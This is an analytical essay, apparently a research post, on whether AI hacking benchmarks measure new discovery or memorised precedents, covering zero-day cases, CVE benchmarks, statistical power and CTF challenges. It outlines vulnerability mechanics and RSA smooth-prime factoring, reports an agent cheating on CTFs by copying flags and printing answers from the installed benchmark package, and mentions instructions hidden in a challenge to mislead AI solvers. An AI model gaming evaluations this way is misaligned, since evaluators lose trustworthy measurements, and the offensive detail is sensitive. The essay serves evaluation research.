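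Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts when given eight attempts at each, taking a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Only one other model exploited the contract labelled truebit, and no other model exploited the one labelled makina.

Truebit and makina are the only two of the 12 that Cheng and colleagues name, and they do not compare any of the 12 with earlier exploits. It is therefore unclear whether any of them repeat an older exploit, as Onyx repeated Hundred Finance. Other researchers can check, because the team has released the dataset. Truebit and makina would be good places to start, since they account for much of Mythos Preview's lead. If both closely follow older attacks, part of that lead may come from better recall of those attacks.

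The dollar total doesn't measure how new the flaws are. It depends on how much money each contract held, so a copied flaw can add more to the total than an original one if its contract held more money. This weighting is reasonable because the benchmark measures possible theft.

### Unreported bugs in old public code

Anthropic has also tested Mythos Preview on zero-days. Unlike items published after the training cutoff, zero-days have no patch or advisory that could have reached the training data early, which is why Carlini and colleagues call the discovery of a zero-day genuine.

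The model may still have read reports of similar bugs, and these could have helped much more with some of the bugs the team describes than with others.

The 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system is a very familiar type of mistake. Part of the file server copies data from an incoming request into a space with 96 bytes left, but the only length check allows up to 400. This is nearly the same mistake as the one in the invented image viewer. FreeBSD (2026) published the fix in March as CVE-2026-4747. According to OpenCVE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026), the same flaw was also in another part of FreeBSD, a separate library used by ordinary programs.

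Mythos Preview would not have needed a specific precedent to find a missing length check. Carlini and colleagues call the vulnerability relatively simple, and suggest that people skip such code because they assume someone has already checked it. The model scanned hundreds of files over several hours, so finding the bug took thoroughness more than a new idea.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug is more intricate. It is in code from 1998 that handles acknowledgements, which are messages listing the parts of a transmission that have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, and it checks that the end of each acknowledged range is plausible but does not check the start. This omission is normally harmless. A second flaw makes the code write through an invalid pointer if one message both removes the only gap in the list and adds a new one. That looks impossible, because the start of the range would have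 to be both below one number and above a larger one.

But OpenBSD compared these numbers by subtracting one from the other, which gives a result with the wrong sign when they are about 2³¹ apart. Because nothing checked the start of the range, an attacker could choose a value that far away, making both comparisons succeed and crashing the computer. Missing checks, invalid pointers and subtractions that overflow are all well-known mistakes, but their combination is specific to this code, and Carlini and colleagues mention no earlier bug like it.

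Mythos Preview's training data very likely included this code, which has been public for decades, but no description of the flaw. The team ran the agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, and the run that found this bug cost under $50. These figures are a poor measure of how hard the bug was to find, because the team pointed each agent at a different file and few could have started with the one containing the bug.

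The FFmpeg bug shows how easy it is to find a precedent for a bug by describing it loosely. FFmpeg, a video library, keeps a table of which slice of a picture each block belongs to. It marks unassigned blocks with −1, which the table stores as 65,535. If an attacker divides a picture into 65,536 slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, and the program can't distinguish it from the marker. The SQLite bug also involved −1 as a special value, and Mythos Preview may well have been trained on Google's analysis of it, published in 2024. But SQLite's code failed to handle the special value, whereas FFmpeg's code let an ordinary slice number reach the value reserved for the marker. Knowing about the SQLite bug would therefore hardly help anyone decide where to look in a video decoder.

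Outsiders could check only a few such cases. When Carlini and colleagues published their report in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details. For some of these, they published cryptographic fingerprints that would let them prove later that they already had the files, but readers can't use the fingerprints to compare the bugs with older ones. Judging by Google's variant counts, the thousands of undisclosed findings probably include many variants of known bugs, but outsiders could not tell how many.

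### Known techniques in new exploits

The argument about zero-days concerns finding bugs, which Epoch AI stresses is a separate skill from exploiting them in its June 2026 review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview. The review found a real jump in exploiting bugs, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The evidence of progress is therefore stronger for exploitation, where known techniques carry over more easily from one bug to the next.

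Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the model reused known techniques, and they credit language models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". Against FreeBSD, the model used return-oriented programming, a long-established technique that strings together fragments of code already present in the target. The result was too long for a single request, so the model had to adapt the technique by spreading it over six.

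The team also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. In other tests on known kernel bugs, it occasionally cited published walkthroughs, so it may have relied on memory here too. The team acknowledges that the model could have drawn on prior knowledge for the exploits described in detail, but doubts it because the model's exploits for zero-days were about as sophisticated.

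This argument is fair up to a point, since a model that can write such exploits without a published answer does not need one. But it may still use a published answer when it has one, and readers could not examine most of the zero-day exploits the team offered for comparison.

One of the published exploits combines a known technique with a possibly new solution. It starts from a flaw that lets an ordinary program read one byte of memory that the kernel has already freed. To control which byte, the model used what Carlini and colleagues call "a standard kernel-exploitation technique". It then needed a particular memory address, but a defence blocked the usual way of finding it. The model worked out that the kernel's stack, the working memory for the call it was making, would hold a copy of the address, and that the defence did not block reads there. The team present this as the model's own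 solution and cite no earlier source for it. Even if one exists, the exploit required both a textbook method and some reasoning about an obstacle, and a test that records only success or failure cannot distinguish between them.

### Methods with no known public description

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides better evidence of a method that the model did not copy. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 patched bugs in V8. They gave each model a description of the bug and the patch, but no proof of concept, and graded it on 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's code. Mythos Preview reached the final step on 18 of the 41 bugs in the main version of the test.

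One of Mythos Preview's exploits was for CVE-2023-6702. The bug is a poor test item by date, because Google had patched it years before the model's release and researchers had already exploited it. Their talk, *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, describes the second valid entry in v8CTF, Google's reward programme for V8 exploits. Mythos Preview took a different route from the original exploit. Lee and Brumley report that Lee and its author had privately discussed the same plan as the model's but rejected it as too complex to carry out reliably.

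Here the bug was old and the attack apparently new, the reverse of the Onyx case. An evaluator who sorted items by date would have kept Onyx for a model with a mid-2023 cutoff and excluded CVE-2023-6702 for Mythos Preview.

Lee is well placed to know what other researchers had published about the bug, though nobody can search every forum post and slide deck in a model's training data. If two experts had already come up with the plan in conversation, its components were probably familiar to people who work on V8, and the model may have combined them in a way that nobody had written down. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley works, also says that human experts had dismissed the approach, but it helped develop the benchmark, so this is not independent confirmation.

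Lee and Brumley considered whether the models had memorised exploits more generally. Their grader runs each submission several times with the memory arranged differently, so an address copied from a write-up fails. None of the 429 submissions they found with fixed addresses earned credit. The models seemed to draw on knowledge of bug patterns and ways of building exploits, which the researchers compare to how a human expert works. They do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

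The changing addresses prevent only the crudest copying. A well-written public exploit calculates the addresses it needs each time, so a model that remembered the whole procedure could still pass. The test's instructions also told each model that it had no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should ignore anything it thought it knew. This may have changed what the models wrote about their sources, but it could not remove what they had learned. The public version is also no longer much of a challenge. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on it, while noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on a version rebuilt from the previous three months' bugs.

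A test without a prepared solution avoids some of these problems. In an ordinary hacking challenge, the author plants a flaw and knows the solution, and may have taken both from an older challenge. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose design had gone through a security review and in which nobody had deliberately planted a flaw. There was therefore no intended solution that could have leaked or that the designers could have borrowed.

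In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Thesis9 reported that both Astra models did original security research. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. The missing defenders and safeguards affect what the result means for real companies more than its novelty. The setup error could affect both if it let the models skip a step that would have required a discovery.

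"Original research" can mean anything from finding an unreported flaw of a common type to inventing a technique. A network without a planted weakness can still have ordinary ones, since companies build networks from standard products and make common mistakes. But an attack on a whole network takes many steps, and a model that can only repeat published attacks will fail if even one step requires something unpublished. The Zero Energy result is good evidence that the Astra models can come up with such a step. Determining how far they had to go beyond known methods would require comparing each step with earlier work.

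### Attackers reuse methods too

People often argue that a close precedent for a test item doesn't matter because human attackers also reuse known methods, as Carlini and colleagues point out. For example, Onyx's users lost $2.1 million to an attack that was already public.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from vulnerabilities that are public but that some users have not yet patched. The patch helps attackers by showing them where the bug is. Even an exploit that a model recites from memory can do damage on an unpatched machine. Evaluators who want to measure present danger therefore have no strong reason to exclude old vulnerabilities that real systems still have.

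This is a convincing argument about risk, but it does not support claims about novelty. If evaluators present a high score as evidence of original discovery, they cannot dismiss a close precedent by saying that originality was irrelevant.

Comparing models with human attackers can also mislead, because they differ in how much they have read. A person who has studied a few dozen write-ups and solves a new problem has probably had to adapt something, because a close match among so few is unlikely. A language model may have read most of the write-ups ever published. This makes it more dangerous where precedents exist, since it can apply obscure ones that few attackers know, but its successes are weaker evidence of how it would perform without them. An expert and a model could score the same on a set of recent bugs and do very differently on a bug with no precedent.

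The OpenBSD bug and the exploit for CVE-2023-6702 are both combinations of known parts. Some would say that the best human exploits are too, and that nothing is wholly new. But combining several familiar ideas that nobody had put together is a much larger step than reusing the Hundred Finance attack against Onyx.

Novelty also matters for risk once defenders respond. To prevent the empty-market attack, Savon advises developers to deposit a small amount in each new market in the same transaction that creates it. Maintainers can also search for other places that need an old fix. If a model succeeds mainly where there is a close precedent, such work should steadily reduce what it can attack, at least in code that people maintain. A model that can manage without precedents would still find flaws after all the known patterns were fixed, and defenders could not use a list of old bugs to locate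 them.

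## Success rates on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after the cutoff

Tracing an exploit to its precedents takes expert work, and few evaluators do it for a whole test set. Many run a simpler check for memorised answers, comparing the model's success rates on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training cutoff. Most of these comparisons have found no significant difference, and evaluators cite them as evidence that memorisation contributes little to the scores. But the samples are usually too small to rule out a large effect, and even equal success rates would not show that the newer vulnerabilities were unfamiliar to the model.

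### How the comparison works

Suppose a model solves a share b of the vulnerabilities whose published answers it doesn't remember. Suppose also that it remembers the answers to a share m of the older ones, and that remembering an answer always leads to success. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the expected success rates are

before the cutoff: b + m(1 − b)

after the cutoff: b

and the gap between them is m(1 − b). If b and m are both 5%, the model solves 9.75% of the older items and 5% of the newer ones. It remembers only one older answer in twenty, yet nearly half of its successes on the older items come from memory.

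Remembering an answer from training does not guarantee success. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* gives some idea of how much an answer helps. In its set of kernel tasks, KEX-bench, agents had to turn known bugs into a specific kind of control over the kernel, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen address. They succeeded in 7.5% of cases with a description of the bug and its patch, and in 22.8% when they also had a proof of concept. A proof of concept that a model only half remembers from training would probably help less.

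### Studies that found no significant difference

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It uses 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, mostly in C and C++, that Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz had found and developers had since fixed. The agent receives the unpatched code and a short description of the bug, and must write an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one.

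The vulnerabilities became public between January 2017 and April 2025. Wang's team divided them into those published before and after each model's cutoff, for the four models with more than 50 newer ones. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts, and a negative figure means the model did better on the newer vulnerabilities.

| Model | Success before the cutoff | Success after the cutoff | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
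|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | −0.6 (−7.7 to 6.5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | 4.1 (0.0 to 8.2) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | −0.2 (−5.4 to 5.0) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | −0.4 (−3.2 to 2.4) |

Two standard statistical tests gave p-values between 0.11 and 0.93. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal, and researchers usually call a gap significant when p is below 0.05. None of the four gaps meets that threshold, and three of the models did slightly better on the newer items.

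Wang and colleagues also checked whether the newer vulnerabilities were harder. They used the length of the crashing input that OSS-Fuzz had found as a rough measure of difficulty, because agents do much worse when a long input is needed. The lengths were distributed similarly before and after the cutoff.

The description in the prompt makes this a weaker test of memory than it may seem. It usually gives the approximate location and cause of the bug, which is much of what a model could have learned from an old report, so remembering the report helps less. Wang's team also ran GPT-4.1 without the descriptions, where memory should help more. The model reproduced 3.5% of all the vulnerabilities in the benchmark and 3.5% of the newer ones (5 of 142). This is better evidence against recall than the main result, but with only five successes, the true rate on newer items could plausibly be anywhere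 from 1.5% to 8%.

GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about two-fifths in the main test, a drop large enough to deserve attention despite its p-value. Harder items are not a very convincing explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no worse on the 88 items newer than its cutoff than on older ones, and those 88 are also newer than GPT-4.1's earlier cutoff. o4-mini, tested on the same 142 newer items as GPT-4.1, also did no worse on them than on older ones, though it solved only four of the 142. Chance could easily explain GPT-4.1's fall, because one low result among four models is unremarkable, but the model may also have remembered some of the older answers.

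*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) set agents a longer task using bugs from the same fuzzing service. The agent gets the code without a description and has to find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it, and repair it without breaking the program's own tests. With no limit on cost, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.2% of the items from before its cutoff and 34.8% of the later ones. With a limit of $10 per item, the figures were 19.4% and 18.8%. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but this was not significant either (p = 0.16 or 0.19, depending on the test).

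Shi's team does not give the number of newer items, but the percentages and p-values are consistent with about 46 for GPT-5.2, which solved 6 of them. If so, the 95% interval for the fall in its success rate runs from about −2 to 19 percentage points. For Opus 4.5 without a cost limit, the percentages are consistent with about 69 newer items, and the interval runs from roughly −12 to 12 points.

The definition of success is also a problem, because the agent passes if it finds and repairs any vulnerability in the code, not just the listed one. In the main run, Opus 4.5 passed on 19.2% of items, but it both passed and stopped the crash from the listed bug on only 7.6%. Roughly three in five of its successes were therefore probably on other bugs, yet Shi and colleagues sorted the items by the date of the listed bug. An agent could succeed on an "old" item by finding a bug that nobody had ever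 reported. Counting only the listed bugs would have tested recall better, but would have left even fewer successes to compare.

*SEC-bench* used much smaller samples, with 15 vulnerabilities from each side of the cutoff. GPT-4o wrote a working proof of concept for one older vulnerability and no newer ones, and Claude 3 Haiku wrote none. GPT-4o repaired 5 older and 6 newer vulnerabilities, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 3 older and 2 newer ones. Each model's older and newer results on a task differed by at most one vulnerability, or 6.7 percentage points. Repeating an identical test can change the score by more than that, since one agent's success rate had a standard deviation of 7.9 points across five runs with o3-mini.

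Researchers can also plant a new vulnerability in a test. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes 346 tasks built around 12 simulated web systems. The researchers put a zero-day with no public documentation into one of the systems, but comparing it with the other 11 would reveal little about memory, because the systems differ so much for other reasons. When models listed the possible weaknesses of each system, the average overlap with a list made by experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.5 for two systems and below 0.1 for three others.

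### How large an effect these tests can miss

GPT-4.1's result on CyberGym is a good example of what a non-significant difference leaves open. Its success rates were p₁ = 133/1,365 before the cutoff and p₂ = 8/142 after it. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/1,365 + p₂(1 − p₂)/142]

which comes to 4.1 ± 4.1 percentage points, or roughly 0 to 8. The formula is a little rough with only eight successes, and a method better suited to small counts gives −1 to 7. Either way, the data fit no effect at all about as well as they fit a very large one. At the upper end of the range, the model would solve only about 2% of the newer vulnerabilities, compared with nearly 10% of the older ones.

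The newer items account for about 85% of the variance in this estimate, so adding thousands more old vulnerabilities would hardly narrow the interval.

Researchers can also calculate in advance a test's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose GPT-4.1's true success rate was 9.7% on older items and half that on newer ones. With CyberGym's sample sizes, the difference would be statistically significant a little less than half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true rate on newer items would have to be as low as about 3%.

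No drop in o4-mini's success rate could have been statistically significant. It solved 2.4% of the older items, so even if it had solved none of the 142 newer ones, p would have been above 0.05. GPT-4o succeeded at only one proof of concept in *SEC-bench*, so no drop there could have been significant either. Its repairs would have had to drop from 5 out of 15 to zero for the change to be significant.

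Detecting smaller effects takes far more post-cutoff vulnerabilities than any of these benchmarks has. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 10% to 5%, an evaluator needs about 430 vulnerabilities on each side of the cutoff. For a fall from 10% to 8%, the evaluator needs about 3,200 on each side, more than twice the total in CyberGym. An effect that small could still matter, because it would mean that a fifth of the successes on older vulnerabilities came from memory.

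These calculations treat every vulnerability as independent, so the true intervals are probably wider. For example, 103 of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym come from GNU Binutils, a set of programming tools, and an agent that understands one of its file formats may solve several of them.

Dating errors also make the two groups' success rates look more alike. If the training data already contained the patches for a tenth of the newer items, and the model recalled those patches as often as patches for the older items, the expected gap would shrink by a tenth.

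KEX-bench has only three post-cutoff CVEs. Its team recorded 990 outcomes by testing 11 combinations of agent and model in two settings, but warns that these outcomes are not independent because they repeat the same 45 tasks. Running more models on the three CVEs gives a better estimate of how hard those three are, but little information about newer vulnerabilities in general.

The three also differ in platform and difficulty. Without a proof of concept, the strongest combination solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks but 1 of 20 Windows tasks, so its score on three CVEs would depend heavily on how many were for Windows. Even if all the tasks were equally hard, a model that solves a third of them would fail three in a row about 30% of the time. The team seems right to have declined to calculate a combined rate for before and after the cutoff.

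### Repairs that got worse after a model's release

One study did find a consistent fall in success rates. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of agents to turn CVE entries into tasks that a model can attempt on a running system. The resulting benchmark, LiveCVEBench, has 190 tasks from 153 code repositories, drawn from CVEs published between May and December 2025. The model being tested reads a complaint written as if by an ordinary user, then has to find and repair the flaw. Automated tests check that the attack now fails and the software still works.

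Every model did worse on vulnerabilities published after its release, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one of the agent frameworks.

The release date is a poor substitute for the training cutoff because companies usually release a model months after its cutoff. This comparison counts a vulnerability published in between as old, though the model's pretraining data cannot contain its advisory. For some models, the split hardly tests memory. According to Shi and colleagues, the cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5 is May 2025, so almost every vulnerability in LiveCVEBench is newer than that, including those published before the model's release. If Opus 4.5 did worse on vulnerabilities published after its release, as the single exception implies, remembered advisories are unlikely to be the main reason, though they could have contributed if newer data or early patches reached the model.

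Luo and colleagues raise contamination as a possible cause of the fall, but after studying the agents' logs, they mainly blame unfamiliar repositories. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps on the older vulnerabilities and 10.3 on the newer ones. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step 6 in one older case, but in a newer one it spent 34 steps exploring and then ran out of time while trying to set up its testing tools.

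These delays are consistent with unfamiliar code, but a model that remembered an old patch would also go to the right file sooner, and a well-hidden bug takes longer to find even in familiar code. Comparing older and newer vulnerabilities in the same repository would be more informative. LiveCVEBench allows few such comparisons because its 190 tasks come from 153 repositories.

CyberGym has about eight vulnerabilities per project, and many are in long-established programs such as FFmpeg. The models have probably read much of the code around both the newer and older bugs. If familiarity with the code matters as much as Luo's team thinks, this could help explain why scores stayed level on CyberGym but fell on LiveCVEBench.

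The mix of bugs may also have changed. Across the models, the success rate on LiveCVEBench ranged from 10.8% for code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's code, to 46.6% for flaws that let an attacker run operating-system commands. If a fifth of the tasks moved from the easier type to the harder one, the overall score would fall by about 7 percentage points even if the models stayed the same. Luo's team noticed that the kinds of vulnerability were shifting, with more in AI software.

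These results concern repair, and a fall in repair success need not mean an equal fall in the ability to attack. A model that remembers a patch already has the answer to a repair task, but it would still have to write an exploit to attack. The same model can also be much better at repair than at attack. In CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of the bugs when given an input that triggered them, but completed the whole process of finding, triggering and repairing a bug only 19.2% of the time.

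### Why equal scores are hard to interpret

If a model had the same success rate on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after the cutoff, and the sample was very large and the two groups equally difficult, this would be good evidence that remembering published answers made little difference. But the newer vulnerabilities could still be close copies of older ones.

Let k be the share of items that have a close precedent in the training data, and suppose it is the same on both sides. The model solves a share v of these items and a share u of the rest. If it remembers no answers, its success rate is

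kv + (1 − k)u

both before and after the cutoff. With invented values of 40% for k, 20% for v and 3% for u, the rate is 9.8% on both sides. The evaluator would see no drop at the cutoff and might conclude that the model can handle new vulnerabilities about 10% of the time. On vulnerabilities without a close precedent, however, it would succeed only 3% of the time.

CyberGym may well contain many such precedents, because its bugs come from one fuzzing service that tests many of the same projects year after year. All the bugs are ones that automatic memory checks can detect. In 458 of the 1,507 (30%), the program crashes because it reads past the end of a block of heap memory, which programs reserve while running. Incomplete fixes are also a common source of variants, and while testing the agents, Wang and colleagues found 18 past patches that had not fully fixed the bug. The maintainers of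 GDAL, a library for map data, needed three code changes to deal with one flaw.

Wang's team removed items that shared a patch, and some whose crashes followed similar paths through the code. This reduces repetition within the benchmark but doesn't compare its items with the training data, so a bug from 2025 could still closely resemble one from 2019 that the team left out of the benchmark.

A fall in success rates after the cutoff is also ambiguous. The table lists the main possible explanations and how an evaluator could tell them apart. An "earlier model" is one whose cutoff comes before both groups of items, so it cannot have been trained on the answers to either.

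| What is happening | Success rate after the cutoff | Useful further check |
|---|---|---|
| No memorised answers, few close precedents | Same | Search for precedents of each item |
| No memorised answers, many close precedents on both sides | Same | Separate rates for items with and without a close precedent |
| Memorised answers, but easier newer items | Same | An earlier model, which should do better on the newer items |
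| Memorised answers | Lower | An earlier model, which should show no fall |
| Newer items in unfamiliar code | Lower | Older and newer items from the same repository |
| Harder newer items | Lower | An earlier model, which should also show a fall |

Several of these can happen at once and partly cancel out. The earlier model is a useful control because nobody has to judge which bugs are hard, but older models tend to solve fewer items. On CyberGym, o4-mini solved only four of the 142 newer items, which is too few to show a drop in its success rate.

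Results for one model may also not hold for the next. Shi and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4 on an expanded set of 920 vulnerabilities. It succeeded on 65.9%, about three times the rate of GPT-5.2-Codex on the original 615. They compare success rates before and after the cutoff only for the older models, so it is unclear whether memory contributed to the improvement.

Nobody can repeat the comparison on CyberGym for the newest models, because their cutoffs fall after its most recent vulnerability, which dates from April 2025. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a cutoff in June 2026. The benchmark's own data has also been online since 2025. Developers still use CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues list reports on several Claude models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 that include it. Anyone who cites the 2025 comparison to support such a score assumes that the newer model remembers no more of the answers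 than GPT-4.1 or o4-mini did.

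## New competition challenges and old solution write-ups

Evaluators who run out of recent vulnerabilities can turn to hacking competitions, because organisers write new challenges all year round. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports that CTFtime, a website that tracks these competitions, recorded 192 online ones between January and August 2025. A model cannot have memorised the solution to a challenge published after its training cutoff, but the challenge may well rely on a technique that older write-ups explain.

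### How authors build challenges

A challenge author usually picks a flaw, writes a program or website that contains it, and puts the flag where players can reach it only by exploiting the flaw. *AICrypto* (2025) describes a typical cryptography challenge, in which players get the source code of a flawed encryption program and its output, and have to recover the original text.

One classic is RSA with badly chosen parameters. RSA is an encryption method whose public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who can factor N can read the messages, which is infeasible if the primes are large and well chosen. A well-known mistake is to pick a p for which p − 1 has only small prime factors. If M is a multiple of p − 1, then by Fermat's little theorem p divides 2ᴹ − 1. Unless q divides it too,

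p = gcd(2ᴹ − 1, N)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds quickly even for huge numbers. The attacker doesn't need to know p to find a suitable M, because multiplying enough small primes together will produce one. As a toy example, take N = 1,457 and M = 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The greatest common divisor of 2³⁰ − 1 and 1,457 is 31, so N is 31 × 47.

An author can turn this into a new challenge by choosing new primes, a new story and a new flag. Every number would differ from those in older challenges, but an old solution script would work once the player pasted in the new N. *Chain of Thought F\*\*\*s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026) mentions a challenge called "Smooth RSA" at the 2026 Insomni'hack competition. Mathematicians call a number smooth if it has only small prime factors, so the challenge probably used this mistake or a similar one.

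Another classic is the overflow. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "puffin", from the university competition CSAW. The program reserves 32 bytes for the player's input but reads up to 47 characters, so the excess can overwrite a neighbouring variable. If that variable is no longer zero, the program prints the flag. In a third kind of challenge, a website's developers have left the folder with their code's full history on the public server. Players download it and find the flag in an earlier version.

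Organisers have good reasons to repeat such techniques. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) notes that competitions often train new security professionals, who can apply the patterns they learn in real security tests. Each year brings new beginners who need to learn the classic techniques. Some teachers also repeat a technique deliberately. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020) describes a system that gives each player a different version of the same task, with its own flag, to stop players from sharing answers. Old challenges also stay in use as practice material. *CTF Archive* (2025) explains how one public collection rehosts them, using a small program to check the flag when the original server is gone.

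There appears to be no count of how many new challenges reuse an old technique, comparable to Google's counts of variants among zero-days.

### Challenges written with AI in mind

Apvrille and Cauquil, who both help run competitions, told a conference in May 2026 that AI "has been heavily trained on existing CTF material". They advised challenge authors to explore niche topics, which are less likely to appear in models' training data, and to add misleading elements such as vulnerable code that no attacker can reach.

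Countermeasures against AI models are hard to keep up. Apvrille's *CTFs and AI* (2026) lists dozens of them and their weaknesses. Using protocols with little documentation helps, but few such protocols exist. Tricks new to the models help only until the models learn them. For the competition Ph0wn, Apvrille hid instructions in a beginners' challenge for AI models to give out a fake flag. The instructions fooled several chatbots in the winter of 2025–26, but by spring an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the real flag in four minutes.

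In *ritsec 2026* (2026), the challenges lead for RITSEC, a university competition, describes taking the opposite approach with several of that year's challenges, designing them to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a language model almost no time. One hid the flag behind calculations with impossibly large numbers, which a trick from number theory makes manageable. The competition banned AI solvers, and the organisers looked more closely at teams that answered very quickly.

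Challenge authors may also put in less effort. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says the competition banned language models partly because authors fear that AI will solve their challenges and waste their work. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026) asks why anyone would write a challenge to teach something if players will solve it with a language model. If fewer people spend weeks on original ideas, new competitions could rely more on old ideas.

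A 2026 competition could therefore contain more or fewer familiar techniques than one from 2020. If a model does worse on the newer challenges, that may be because the challenge writers left out well-known techniques.

### Archived and live challenges

Lee, Bae and Yun compared old and new challenges directly. They tested three models, each in two agent programs, on 180 archived challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a collection from CSAW competitions held between 2017 and 2023. They then entered the same agents in five live competitions in 2025. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge and could spend about $3 on each attempt.

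On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the archived challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations of model and agent did worse in the live competitions. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The archived challenges are older than all three models' training cutoffs, and many have public write-ups.

This gap is much clearer than those in the before-and-after comparisons on real vulnerabilities, but its cause is uncertain. Lee and colleagues did not match the challenges for difficulty. CTFtime's difficulty weights for the archived and live competitions were broadly similar, but each weight covers a whole competition rather than individual challenges. The team acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

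The number of human teams that solved each challenge would be a better guide to difficulty, at least for older competitions. That count has become less reliable as more players use AI. RITSEC disqualified more than 100 of about 800 teams for breaking its ban on AI, and its challenges lead believes many others went undetected.

The models were also old by the time the results came out in 2026, so the 6.3% figure is a poor guide to what current models can do in a live competition. Even in March 2025, Anthropic's Claude solved 32 of the 41 challenges in picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. According to *the ctf scene is dead*, GPT-5.5 and its Pro version can solve a large portion of what smaller organisers can realistically produce. The hardest competitions stayed difficult for longer. In April 2026, Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* reported that AI could not solve most challenges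 at DEF CON or hxp without help, although hxp's cryptography challenges of December 2025 were apparently an exception. Much stronger models have come out since then.

### Searching for answers and being told to forget them

Lee's team also ran two smaller experiments on the archived challenges. In one, they gave an agent called D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it used a published write-up. Once, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contains every flag, and printed the one it needed.

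The percentages correspond to 62 more successes across three models and 180 challenges, so cheating, which is unrelated to training data, could account for most or all of the increase.

In the other experiment, which concerned memory, the researchers ran the agent without the search tool and told it not to use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the assignment. Successes by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 29%, from 49 to 35 out of 360. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that a significant part of the agent's success came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

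That conclusion is too strong. The prompt, like the similar instruction in ExploitBench, could not remove what the models had learned, and a model that followed it cautiously might not use general knowledge it needed. If the 360 outcomes were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A useful control would be to give the same instruction in live competitions, where the model has no solution to remember. If its score fell there too, the instruction itself would be lowering performance.

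The 71 attempts were web look-ups, and the 29% drop in success came from a different agent that had no search tool. A table in He, Dong and colleagues (2026), *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, mistakenly combines the two experiments, listing 71 memorisation events and a 29% drop in success after their removal.

### Training on old solutions

Researchers can check more directly whether old solutions help with new challenges by giving a model those solutions and testing it on different challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on material made from 6,188 write-ups, which covered 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions.

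A write-up describes a finished solution, but an agent needs to learn how to reach one. The original servers and files were often gone, so the team had one language model play the competitor and another imitate the computer's responses. The first model was given only the challenge. The second was also given the write-up and the flag, and could offer a short hint when the first was stuck. The team kept step-by-step records, called trajectories, of the sessions that ended with the right flag, including any mistakes. They trained on 9,464 of these trajectories.

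The same team used real programs in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They got 658 old challenges running again and had two models attempt them. The models solved 274. The team kept at most two trajectories per challenge, which left 486 for training.

Both studies trained versions of the open model Qwen3 and tested them on three collections of older challenges. The largest version improved as follows.

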